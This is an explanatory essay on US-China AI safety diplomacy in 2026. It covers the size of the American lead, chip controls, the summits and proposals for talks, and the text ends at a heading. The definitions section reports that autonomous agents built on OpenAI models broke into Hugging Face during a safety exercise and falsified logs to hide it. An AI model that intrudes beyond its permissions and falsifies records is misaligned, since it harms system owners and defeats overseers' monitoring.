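# Should the United States and China negotiate over AI safety when one of them leads?

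## Who leads in AI, and what there is to negotiate

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems, and the American ones are better by most measures. After a summit in late September 2026, the two governments agreed to keep discussing the dangers of advanced AI and to open a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The Trump administration calls the arrangement the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using its preferred name for advanced AI. The American broadcaster VOA reported that President Trump has made clear he does not want to share the country's technological lead. This raises the question of what the leading country gains by talking to the one behind.

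People who disagree about whether the United States and China should negotiate over AI safety often disagree about the more basic questions of how large the lead is or what the talks would cover. Discussing these questions requires some vocabulary.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The American ones come mainly from Anthropic (the Claude series), OpenAI (the GPT series) and Google. The Chinese models closest to them in capability include DeepSeek's, Moonshot AI's Kimi and the GLM series from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu).

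Training such a model produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. American companies mostly keep their best models "closed", meaning that they hold the weights on their own servers and sell access. The developer of an "open-weight" model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. Most of the leading Chinese companies do this with their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, though Anthropic, in *2028* (2026), sees them moving away from it. Publication is irreversible, which worries the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out, users can remove the safeguards and pass copies on, and the developer can no longer monitor them or withdraw the model.

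In distillation, a company sends a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers to copy the stronger model's abilities. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to it.

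Export controls are US limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. For years they covered chip sales but not rentals, so a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in Southeast Asia. The US Commerce Department has since tightened the rules on such rentals, and Tom's Hardware relays a report that Zhipu has delayed its releases because it lacks chips.

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass harm, and it takes four forms. Misuse is when someone uses a model to help cause harm deliberately, for instance with a pathogen or an attack on a power grid. An accident is when a system fails at a job that lives depend on. Loss of control is when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. Something like this happened on a small scale in 2026, when nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models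 broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The fourth form is a military crisis, which could start when AI gives commanders bad information or too little time, or when one government mistakes another's runaway software for a deliberate attack. These forms can overlap. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The affected government would not know at first that it was an accident.

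### How large the American lead is

A capability lead is the time by which one country's best models are ahead of another's on the same tests. To measure it, an evaluator typically takes a new Chinese model, finds the first American model that scored about as well, and counts the months between their release dates.

The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score. From 2023 to December 2025, when the data end, every model at the top of the index was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

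In May 2026 Epoch AI published a lower number, four months, for a different gap. It measures how far the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones since January 2026. The two comparisons overlap because the strongest open-weight models have lately been Chinese, but this one leaves out any Chinese model whose developer keeps the weights private.

The four-month gap looks longer when measured in index points. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took about eight months to get from one to the other. At the pace Epoch AI reports for the frontier as a whole, 14 points a year, 8 points take roughly seven months. The two measures probably differ because the gap in months is counted back to an older model of equal strength, while the gap in points is measured against the best current model, and the frontier sometimes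 jumps. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking, which matched an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model scored 60.

Matching models is also somewhat arbitrary, because two models almost never have exactly the same score. An evaluator can compare the Chinese model with the next American model above or below it, but this overestimates or underestimates the gap. Another option is to fit smooth lines through the results and compare those, which scaling01 prefers in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

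The choice of tests probably matters most. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI uses a method from school examinations, in which each model is a student with an ability θ and each task is a question with a difficulty δ. It assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and then fits the abilities and difficulties to all the results. On this scale V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds are more than ten times V4 Pro's.

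DeepSeek chose the tests behind its flattering figure. CAISI fixed its list in advance and included two sets of tasks that are not public, which developers could not easily have trained on. On one of these, which asks a model to rewrite software in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three mathematics competitions, both models scored 96% or more. CAISI is part of the US government, which is a reason for some caution, but it committed to its tests beforehand, which addresses the most obvious suspicion, that it picked them to suit the results.

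The same contrast explains the percentages in the press. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March and declared the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3% in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages are differences in test scores and don't measure how long it would take to catch up. When both countries' best models score near the top of a test, a gap of a few percent can represent many months of work.

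Evaluators test cyber skills separately because they bear directly on misuse. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and found them 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as the best models from four months before, and V4 Pro matched one from five months before. GLM-5.2's gap grew to just under seven months on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI says these results can't be generalized to other abilities. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) supports this, as it found the model four months behind in cyber and six months behind overall.

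AISI also warned that its figure did not show whether Chinese models would repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. So far they seem to be taking longer. In July a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that Moonshot's new model reached step 17 of the 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a cyber gap of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3. At the end of November Tom's Hardware reported top scores on the Artificial Analysis index of 65 for the United States and 47 for China, and projected that the lag could reach nine months if the curbs on chip rental and distillation prove effective. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, so these scores are not comparable with those from June.

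Anthropic says only that the American lead is "at least several months" and concedes that such estimates are uncertain. It is also an interested party, since it competes with the Chinese laboratories and campaigns for tighter controls on them. There is one good argument that all the public figures are too low. Evaluators count from release dates, and American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months for this, as a personal estimate. For publicly released models, a lead of six to eight months is a fair reading of the evidence in late 2026.

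### Chips and adoption are separate contests

The American lead is far larger in chips. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as its American rival Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls, though people sometimes repeat that figure as a fact about the present. ChinaTalk reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories already have roughly 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

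The United States has a 16-to-1 advantage in chips but a lead of only half a year in models. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, the institute estimates that the chip advantage should be worth about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese companies recover about half of that. The evidence for the distillation estimate is thin, since it rests on a handful of cases such as DeepSeek's published experiments. If it is roughly right, though, part of China's position depends on access to American models that American companies and officials are now trying to close off.

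China does best in adoption, or at least that is where Americans worry most. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security warns that cheap Chinese models are spreading through the developing world, and that the United States could keep the best technology and still lose influence over much of the globe. The Russian agency ПРАЙМ relayed his argument in *Китай обгоняет США в гонке ИИ за счет дешевых моделей, пишет Bloomberg* (2026). One full run of the simulated network attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro. But China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, by 80,000 Hours' count.

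Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, complains that American debate treats all of this as one thing, so people cite China's electricity supply or number of users as proof that it is about to overtake the United States in models. The differences matter to a negotiator because the country with the best models will be the first to encounter a dangerous new ability. Chips have more to do with how long that lead can last, and Washington could offer them in a deal. Wide adoption multiplies the harm from a flawed model, whether or not it is the best in the world.

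### What "AI talks" can mean

In the most modest kind of talks, the two governments exchange information about serious incidents, how they test models, and which risks they take seriously. The 2026 dialogue is of this kind, and the experts VOA interviewed do not expect it to lead to technological cooperation or comprehensive rules.

Talks on securing AI systems would go further, covering how to keep models from being stolen, being misused or escaping human control. They could produce common standards for guarding model weights or supervising autonomous agents. They would not limit how capable a model may be, so a leading state could in principle sign an agreement without losing any of its lead.

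Unlike a hotline, a cap on computing power or an agreed pause in training would affect the lead itself. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. A limit that bound both sides would let democracies slow down more, provided each side could tell whether the other was complying. Much of the argument over "talks with China" is confused because one person is attacking a mutual pause while another is defending a hotline.

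Arms control means agreements between rivals that limit their weapons or how they hold and use them. The parties remain rivals, but they sign because some outcomes would be bad for both. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each sent inspectors to the other's sites. In a 1971 agreement, each side promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to notify the other at once of any accident that risked nuclear war. The 1971 agreement removed no weapons, and it is much closer to what securing AI systems would involve. Every arms control agreement raises the problem of verification, which is how each side checks that the other keeps its word. Verification is harder for AI because a copy of a model's weights fits on a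 few storage drives, whereas a satellite can photograph a missile silo.

A confidence-building measure is a more modest step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's capabilities. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1988 they agreed to give each other advance notice of long-range missile launches. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the AI dialogue could serve a similar purpose. He also thinks it may already be close to the most the relationship can support, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

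Some argue that the United States and China should negotiate whichever of them leads, because a catastrophe that began in a Chinese laboratory would not stop at China's border. Anthropic and others want the United States to build its lead first, because they expect Beijing to engage more productively with a United States that is well ahead. Stronger sceptics think China would use talks to gain time, information or relief from US chip controls in return for promises that nobody can check. Beijing holds that all countries should write the rules for AI together, and that the chip controls are an attempt to hold China down.

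## What the two governments have discussed and agreed since 2023

### Woodside, Geneva and Peru

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. These were the two governments' first high-level talks on the dangers of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about wanting an emergency line between the capitals. The presidents agreed that their officials should open a dialogue on AI safety and look for risks the two countries could manage together.

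US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to frame an agenda, but the meeting went badly, at least for the Americans. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large US delegation arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, gives a similar account in a September 2026 interview with WVIA, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*. He found the Chinese officials professional and courteous, but thought they had decided to seek geopolitical advantage.

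China's account of the Geneva meeting is shorter and friendlier. 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева* cites the state broadcaster China Radio, which described a constructive exchange on technological risks and global governance. The Chinese side offered to work with other countries, including the United States, on a global framework and standards for AI, and objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector.

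Both sides agree that China raised the restrictions, but they differ over whether this was a diversion. The Americans had come to discuss systems that escape human control and saw chip controls as a separate subject. A Chinese official who regards those controls as the main thing Washington is doing to China in AI would be unlikely to leave them out of a meeting about AI. Center has some reason to blame the other side, since he was describing the failure of his own delegation's initiative, but his account fits what the four attendees told the newspaper.

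The Geneva group did not meet again under Biden, but in November 2024, in his last weeks in office, he and Xi met in Peru and agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement left both countries free to use AI in the sensors, communications and analysis that a president uses to judge whether an attack is under way. These are also part of nuclear command and control, so the Los Angeles Times is too broad in describing the agreement as keeping AI out of it.

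The United States had already written the same rule into its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so only China's agreement was new. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. He says they didn't seem particularly interested.

### From Busan to Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi's meeting in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 produced no agreement on AI. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reproduces the American list of what was agreed, which covers tariffs, rare earths, farm goods and chemicals used to make fentanyl. The two items closest to AI were China's commitment to end its investigations of American semiconductor companies and the United States' commitment to wait until November 2026 to enforce a new export rule against affiliates of blacklisted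 Chinese firms. Washington was therefore willing to bargain over some of its export rules, but it did so as part of a trade deal and without asking for anything on AI safety.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview revived the subject in spring 2026. The company withheld the model from the public to stop hackers from exploiting it. The Los Angeles Times reports that alarm in both capitals led to quiet discussions about the emergency line before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May. A senior administration official told reporters that the White House wanted a communication channel but had not worked out what it would look like or how formal it would be.

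There was little enthusiasm in Washington for going further. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said before the visit that almost no US policymakers supported formal discussions with China on AI governance, because they saw a winner-take-all race. A month earlier, the White House science office had accused Chinese actors of copying American models through industrial-scale distillation, though it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this.

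The US and Chinese presidents agreed in Beijing to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement, and Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed it the following week, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

Bessent had gone further in a CNBC interview, promising a "protocol" to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. Neither Guo's reported remarks nor the passages on AI that the two governments published in September mention a protocol. Beijing would have found such a promise awkward while leading Chinese companies release open-weight models.

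### The Washington summit

Preparations for Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 were discreet. On 7 September China's foreign ministry said only that the two sides were in touch about AI (邵 and 冯, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*). Two weeks later the delegations discussed AI during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchange in standard diplomatic language as "candid, in-depth and constructive". *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, counts a September meeting in the United States as the first round of the AI dialogue and names Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng as its chairs.

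The State Department helped lead the US side in Geneva in 2024, whereas now the two officials who handle tariffs and trade also handle AI. They can settle things that a delegation of AI specialists could not. They can also exchange concessions on AI safety for concessions on chips or soybeans, and some analysts would prefer to keep those subjects separate.

The presidents arrived with different aims. Trump said before the summit that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed this was China's position too. Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always develops under human control. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports both remarks. Xi's statement commits China to very little, but he did not ask to leave things as they are.

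The White House fact sheet contains three sentences on AI, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes in full. According to the fact sheet, the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", would hold the next exchange by November 2026, and had agreed to set up a channel for incidents. The Chinese State Council's version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the American one, is almost identical, but it uses "AI" wherever the American text uses "SI" and places the next exchange "in" rather than "by" November. Officials presumably negotiated the passage line by line. Both governments have therefore confirmed the dialogue and the channel in writing, but not most of what followed.

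The two governments could not agree on what to call the technology. The White House listed "super intelligence" among the things the leaders had agreed on, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, which neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account. Beijing kept calling the arrangement the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The name itself matters little, but the episode shows that American reports of what Xi has accepted can go well beyond what Beijing will put in writing, as also happened in November with a military commitment.

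The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. Militaries already have procedures for such contacts, but the AI channel is new, and the two governments left nearly all of it undefined. The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would pass on, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Neither published text makes clear whether Washington would have to warn Beijing about an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face.

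Beijing afterwards avoided overstating the importance of the arrangement. Asked on 28 September whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Guo said that the United Nations should be the main channel, though China was willing to keep talking to the United States as well, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

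Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Bessent, on the American side, suggested discussing procedures for dealing with autonomous agents that nobody can control and with the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. The second subject is close to the protocol he had promised in May, but by September he was presenting it as something the two sides could discuss.

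### Bessent's speech and the chip rule

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public description of what Washington wants from the dialogue. He said it should protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between them. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Neither point appears in the September texts, and Beijing has not publicly taken up either one.

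According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent also said that the two countries "are establishing" the incident channel, so it was apparently still unfinished more than six weeks after the summit.

Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip controls with an interim rule. The rule increases scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and makes it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced chips remotely through data centres abroad. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent was therefore preparing AI talks with China while his department drafted new limits on China's computing power.

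Washington extended these measures, which China had complained about in Geneva, three days before the presidents met. Xi hosted the meeting anyway. He welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. This is some evidence against the view that Washington must relax its chip controls to get Beijing to negotiate. But it is limited, because Xi had other reasons to want a friendly summit. He was hosting the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) gathering, and he had a trade truce with the United States to protect. Getting Xi to a summit is also easier than getting his officials to agree on how to test AI models.

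Both governments still allow a limited trade in chips. Bessent said after the summit that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers were ordering few. Trump told reporters he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none.

### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*. Bessent gave the most important news about AI the next day.

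Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing two different commitments. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

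The first version is demanding enough that it would raise questions about ship defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles because no sailor has time to decide. The second would probably change very little, since no government is known to start major operations without a human order. It also leaves open whether a commander could approve a whole operation or someone would have to confirm each strike, a question raised in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

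Beijing has not confirmed either version. In China's account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes from Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. No written statement from the meeting contains the agreement Bessent described, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately, but the Chinese government has published nothing that requires its generals to follow the agreement he described.

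On the same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, though so far his statement is the only evidence for this. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he did not describe the guardrails or say when the two countries would negotiate them.

It was also a change of tone. At the APEC summit that week, Trump had rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" while conceding that it had "some bad elements" that people would have to watch. The two positions are compatible if Trump objects to rules made by international bodies but would accept a private arrangement with Xi. Such a deal would suit the White House better than Beijing, which wants the United Nations to have the central role. Or Trump may have no settled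 view. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### The November round and the meeting in Miami

It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing for it through their trade consultations. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave only the month for the next dialogue in a caption on 24 November. By the start of December there appeared to be no public report that the officials had met.

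The two governments may have met without announcing it. They may also regard what the presidents said in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, which the American text allows, since it specifies only an exchange "by November". A delay is just as plausible. Both governments have also agreed to create an incident channel, but neither appears to have announced that it is running.

The next opportunity is the summit of the Group of 20 large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend and that they will meet there, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*. Their meeting will probably matter more than the summit itself. In July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, cited sources who said that Washington had already stripped the agenda of substance and saw Miami mainly as a setting for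 the two leaders. They have not made public what they plan to say about AI. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January, less than four weeks after the summit, so tariffs will probably take up much of their meeting.

### Which commitments bind anyone

The trade agreements of the same period show how the two governments write commitments they want to be able to enforce. In Busan, China promised to buy 12 million metric tons of American soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million tons a year through 2028. In Washington, it also promised to buy at least 10 million tons of coal in each of the next two years. Anyone with customs data can check whether the shipments arrive. None of the AI commitments contains a quantity, and only the November exchange had a deadline.

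The clearest change so far is that officials spend more time on AI. It did not appear in the results of the 2025 summit, but the presidents discussed it at all three of their meetings in 2026. There is no public sign that any of the agreements has changed how an American or Chinese company trains, tests or releases a model. Washington tightened chip policy on its own, and the dialogue had no visible part in that decision.

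A test message would show whether anyone answers the incident channel, but it would be much harder to find out whether the other side reports everything it should. If Beijing heard nothing from Washington for six months, there might have been no serious incidents, or Washington might have kept them quiet.

Neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command system to check that it is keeping the promise made in Peru. This probably does little harm, because neither government has much reason to let software decide on a nuclear launch. For the same reason, the promise probably did not change either government's plans.

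The wider military understanding that Bessent reported is a harder case, because speed matters a great deal in a conventional war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on its recommendations unless someone defines in advance which decisions people must make. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is still "involved". If both militaries drifted into working that way, each could sincerely claim to be keeping the agreement, and neither could tell how much the other's officers were deciding.

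## The case for talks whoever leads

The 2026 dialogue has so far produced little that binds either government, so the case for it depends on what talks could still achieve. Most of the Americans who support it rely on some form of the same argument:

1. China will build dangerous AI systems even if it stays behind the United States, only later.
2. Harm from those systems would cross borders.
3. The United States cannot prevent that harm alone.
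4. Talks can lower the risk, at a cost to the United States that is smaller than the benefit.

If all four premises are true, leading in AI does not remove the American reason to talk.

The size of the American lead mostly affects when China reaches the same capabilities. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra puts the lead at six to nine months, and thinks it could be closer to 18 months if Chinese companies were not distilling American models. Even then, Chinese companies would match today's best American models in about a year and a half. Chhabra was arguing that six to nine months of better cyber capabilities matter a great deal for national security. He may well be right, but the argument for talks only requires that China eventually develop the same capabilities.

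The claim that the United States cannot protect itself alone is less obvious. Bessent said in November that keeping the technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using, The Straits Times reported. He is partly right, because a company with the best model can use it to find and repair flaws in software before anyone else has a model good enough to exploit them. But a head start of a few months would help much less against a pathogen, because developing a vaccine and giving it to everyone takes longer than updating software. And the United States can't by itself rule out a military misunderstanding, however good its models are.

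The last premise compares costs and benefits. Suppose talks reduce the probability of a catastrophe by Δp, the catastrophe would cost the United States H, and the talks cost it C. The talks are worthwhile if Δp × H > C. If a catastrophe would do a trillion dollars of damage, talks that made it 0.1 percentage points less likely would be worth a billion dollars, far more than the cost of flying a delegation to Shenzhen.

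But nobody knows Δp, and C could be large if the talks helped China build better models or gave Washington false confidence. When H is enormous, the formula can also justify almost any concession, because even a tiny estimate of Δp makes the benefit look huge. The case therefore depends on what the talks would do, and supporters of talks disagree about this.

### From verified deals to parallel efforts

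Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, propose a "dual-track strategy" in which the United States keeps competing with China while making deals with it on shared dangers. They think export controls have slowed China down but only delay its development of very powerful AI. One reason they give is that computing power has diminishing returns, so ten times as much of it makes a model much less than ten times better. This is consistent with the American lead being modest in models but much larger in chips.

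Brundage and Werner also think the American lead could itself become dangerous. If the Chinese Communist Party believed that American AI threatened its rule, it might cut corners on safety, concentrate China's AI industry in one national champion, or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan. They therefore want Washington to reassure Beijing that it does not mean to destabilise the Party's authority. On this view, the United States has more reason to talk as its lead grows, because a larger lead is more threatening to Beijing.

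They want commitments that each side can verify, probably by tracking how the other uses computing power. It is doubtful that this would lower the risk enough to justify the concessions, which would presumably include letting China monitor American data centres in return, so their proposal is weakest on the fourth premise. Their own main example is DeepSeek, which they credit with outperforming several top American models with a fraction of the computing power. If a laboratory can do that, an inspector can infer much less about what it has built from how much computing power it used.

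Jake Sullivan wants senior officials to hold sustained talks, even without a verified deal. In the Biden administration he worked to keep the American lead, so that "the technology will work for us rather than against us". In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) argues that intense competition makes diplomacy essential. Some of the dangers he lists, such as terrorists using AI to design a bioweapon, get worse as Chinese models improve. Others hardly depend on who leads. Both militaries already use AI, and he worries that it will leave so little time for decisions that one of their systems sets off a conflict by accident.

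Sullivan thinks nuclear arms control is only a partial guide to negotiating over AI. Inspectors could not easily tell everything an algorithm can do. The same model can help a scientist or an army, whereas the line between a nuclear power station and a bomb is fairly clear. Arms control negotiators dealt mainly with threats between governments, and they knew roughly what a warhead could do. AI negotiators would also have to address threats from terrorists and from systems that pursue aims of their own, as well as competition among private companies, while experts disagree about how capable the technology will become.

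His best example of success is also evidence against him on the fourth premise. The sentence on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. Sullivan says Beijing is inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that agreeing to this one meant breaking with Russia, which had opposed similar language elsewhere. If negotiators needed another year for each new danger, and began when an American model first displayed it, Chinese models would probably catch up before they finished. Sullivan sees the slow pace as a reason to start immediately. Starting early helps if negotiators can identify a danger before any model displays it. They could do that for nuclear launch decisions, but may not be able to for the next unexpected hacking ability.

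The Trump administration's official position is close to Sullivan's. Bessent said in his New York speech that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences but would increasingly need to manage risks together, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, put more weight on technical work. They note that someone could misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whichever country built it. They propose that the two governments discuss how to look for dangers without sharing what they find. For instance, the governments could compare ways of organising a "red team", a group that tries to make a model misbehave to expose its flaws, without revealing which tricks worked. They could also compare ways of running laboratory studies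 that use harmless substitute experiments to measure whether a model helps people make dangerous compounds.

Knight and Singer apply a similar rule to safeguards. They would discuss content filters and usage restrictions, which operate outside the model, but nothing that requires access to its inner workings. This protects American secrets, but users of an open-weight model can leave the filters out, so the safeguards that are safest to discuss would do the least for the Chinese models that worry Knight and Singer most, such as DeepSeek's. Here too, the doubtful premise is that talks would lower the risk enough.

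Knight and Singer cite gene editing as a precedent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins to try to make them resist HIV. The Chinese government first hailed the work, then punished him after scientists around the world objected. It later outlawed unauthorised editing of heritable genes and set up a national ethics committee. Knight and Singer say China's rules are now close to Western ones, "at least on paper". The case shows that Beijing will sometimes adopt foreign safety standards without a treaty. But it did so after a scandal, and it gave up nothing comparable to its hopes of catching up in AI.

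Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, expects even less coordination. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer because its own security requires it, regardless of what the other does. Talks would help each side do this better and see what the other is doing, and a binding agreement would be welcome but not necessary.

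Sheehan thinks each country has something to teach the other. American researchers have more experience testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, while Chinese regulators have spent four years building a system of mandatory registration and testing for AI models. He doesn't want the United States to copy a system designed partly to control information, but he thinks Americans could learn from how it works, since it did not dramatically slow Chinese companies.

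He does not think any of this requires trust. American officials would try to gain confidence that their Chinese counterparts understand the technology, its risks and how to reduce them, without having to believe their promises. This distinction is sensible because knowledge is much harder to fake than good intentions. If a Chinese official says that Beijing takes a danger "very seriously", a long technical conversation will often show whether anyone there has thought hard about it.

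Sheehan's version is still weakest on what talks would add. If Beijing wants to secure its systems for its own reasons, it may be able to do most of that without any dialogue, especially since Chinese researchers can already read much of the American safety research. If it would rather catch up than be careful, understanding the danger better may not change its mind. Talks would help mainly if Chinese officials want to act but don't know how. Sheehan himself says his approach "might well prove insufficient".

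### Learning what the other side knows and fears

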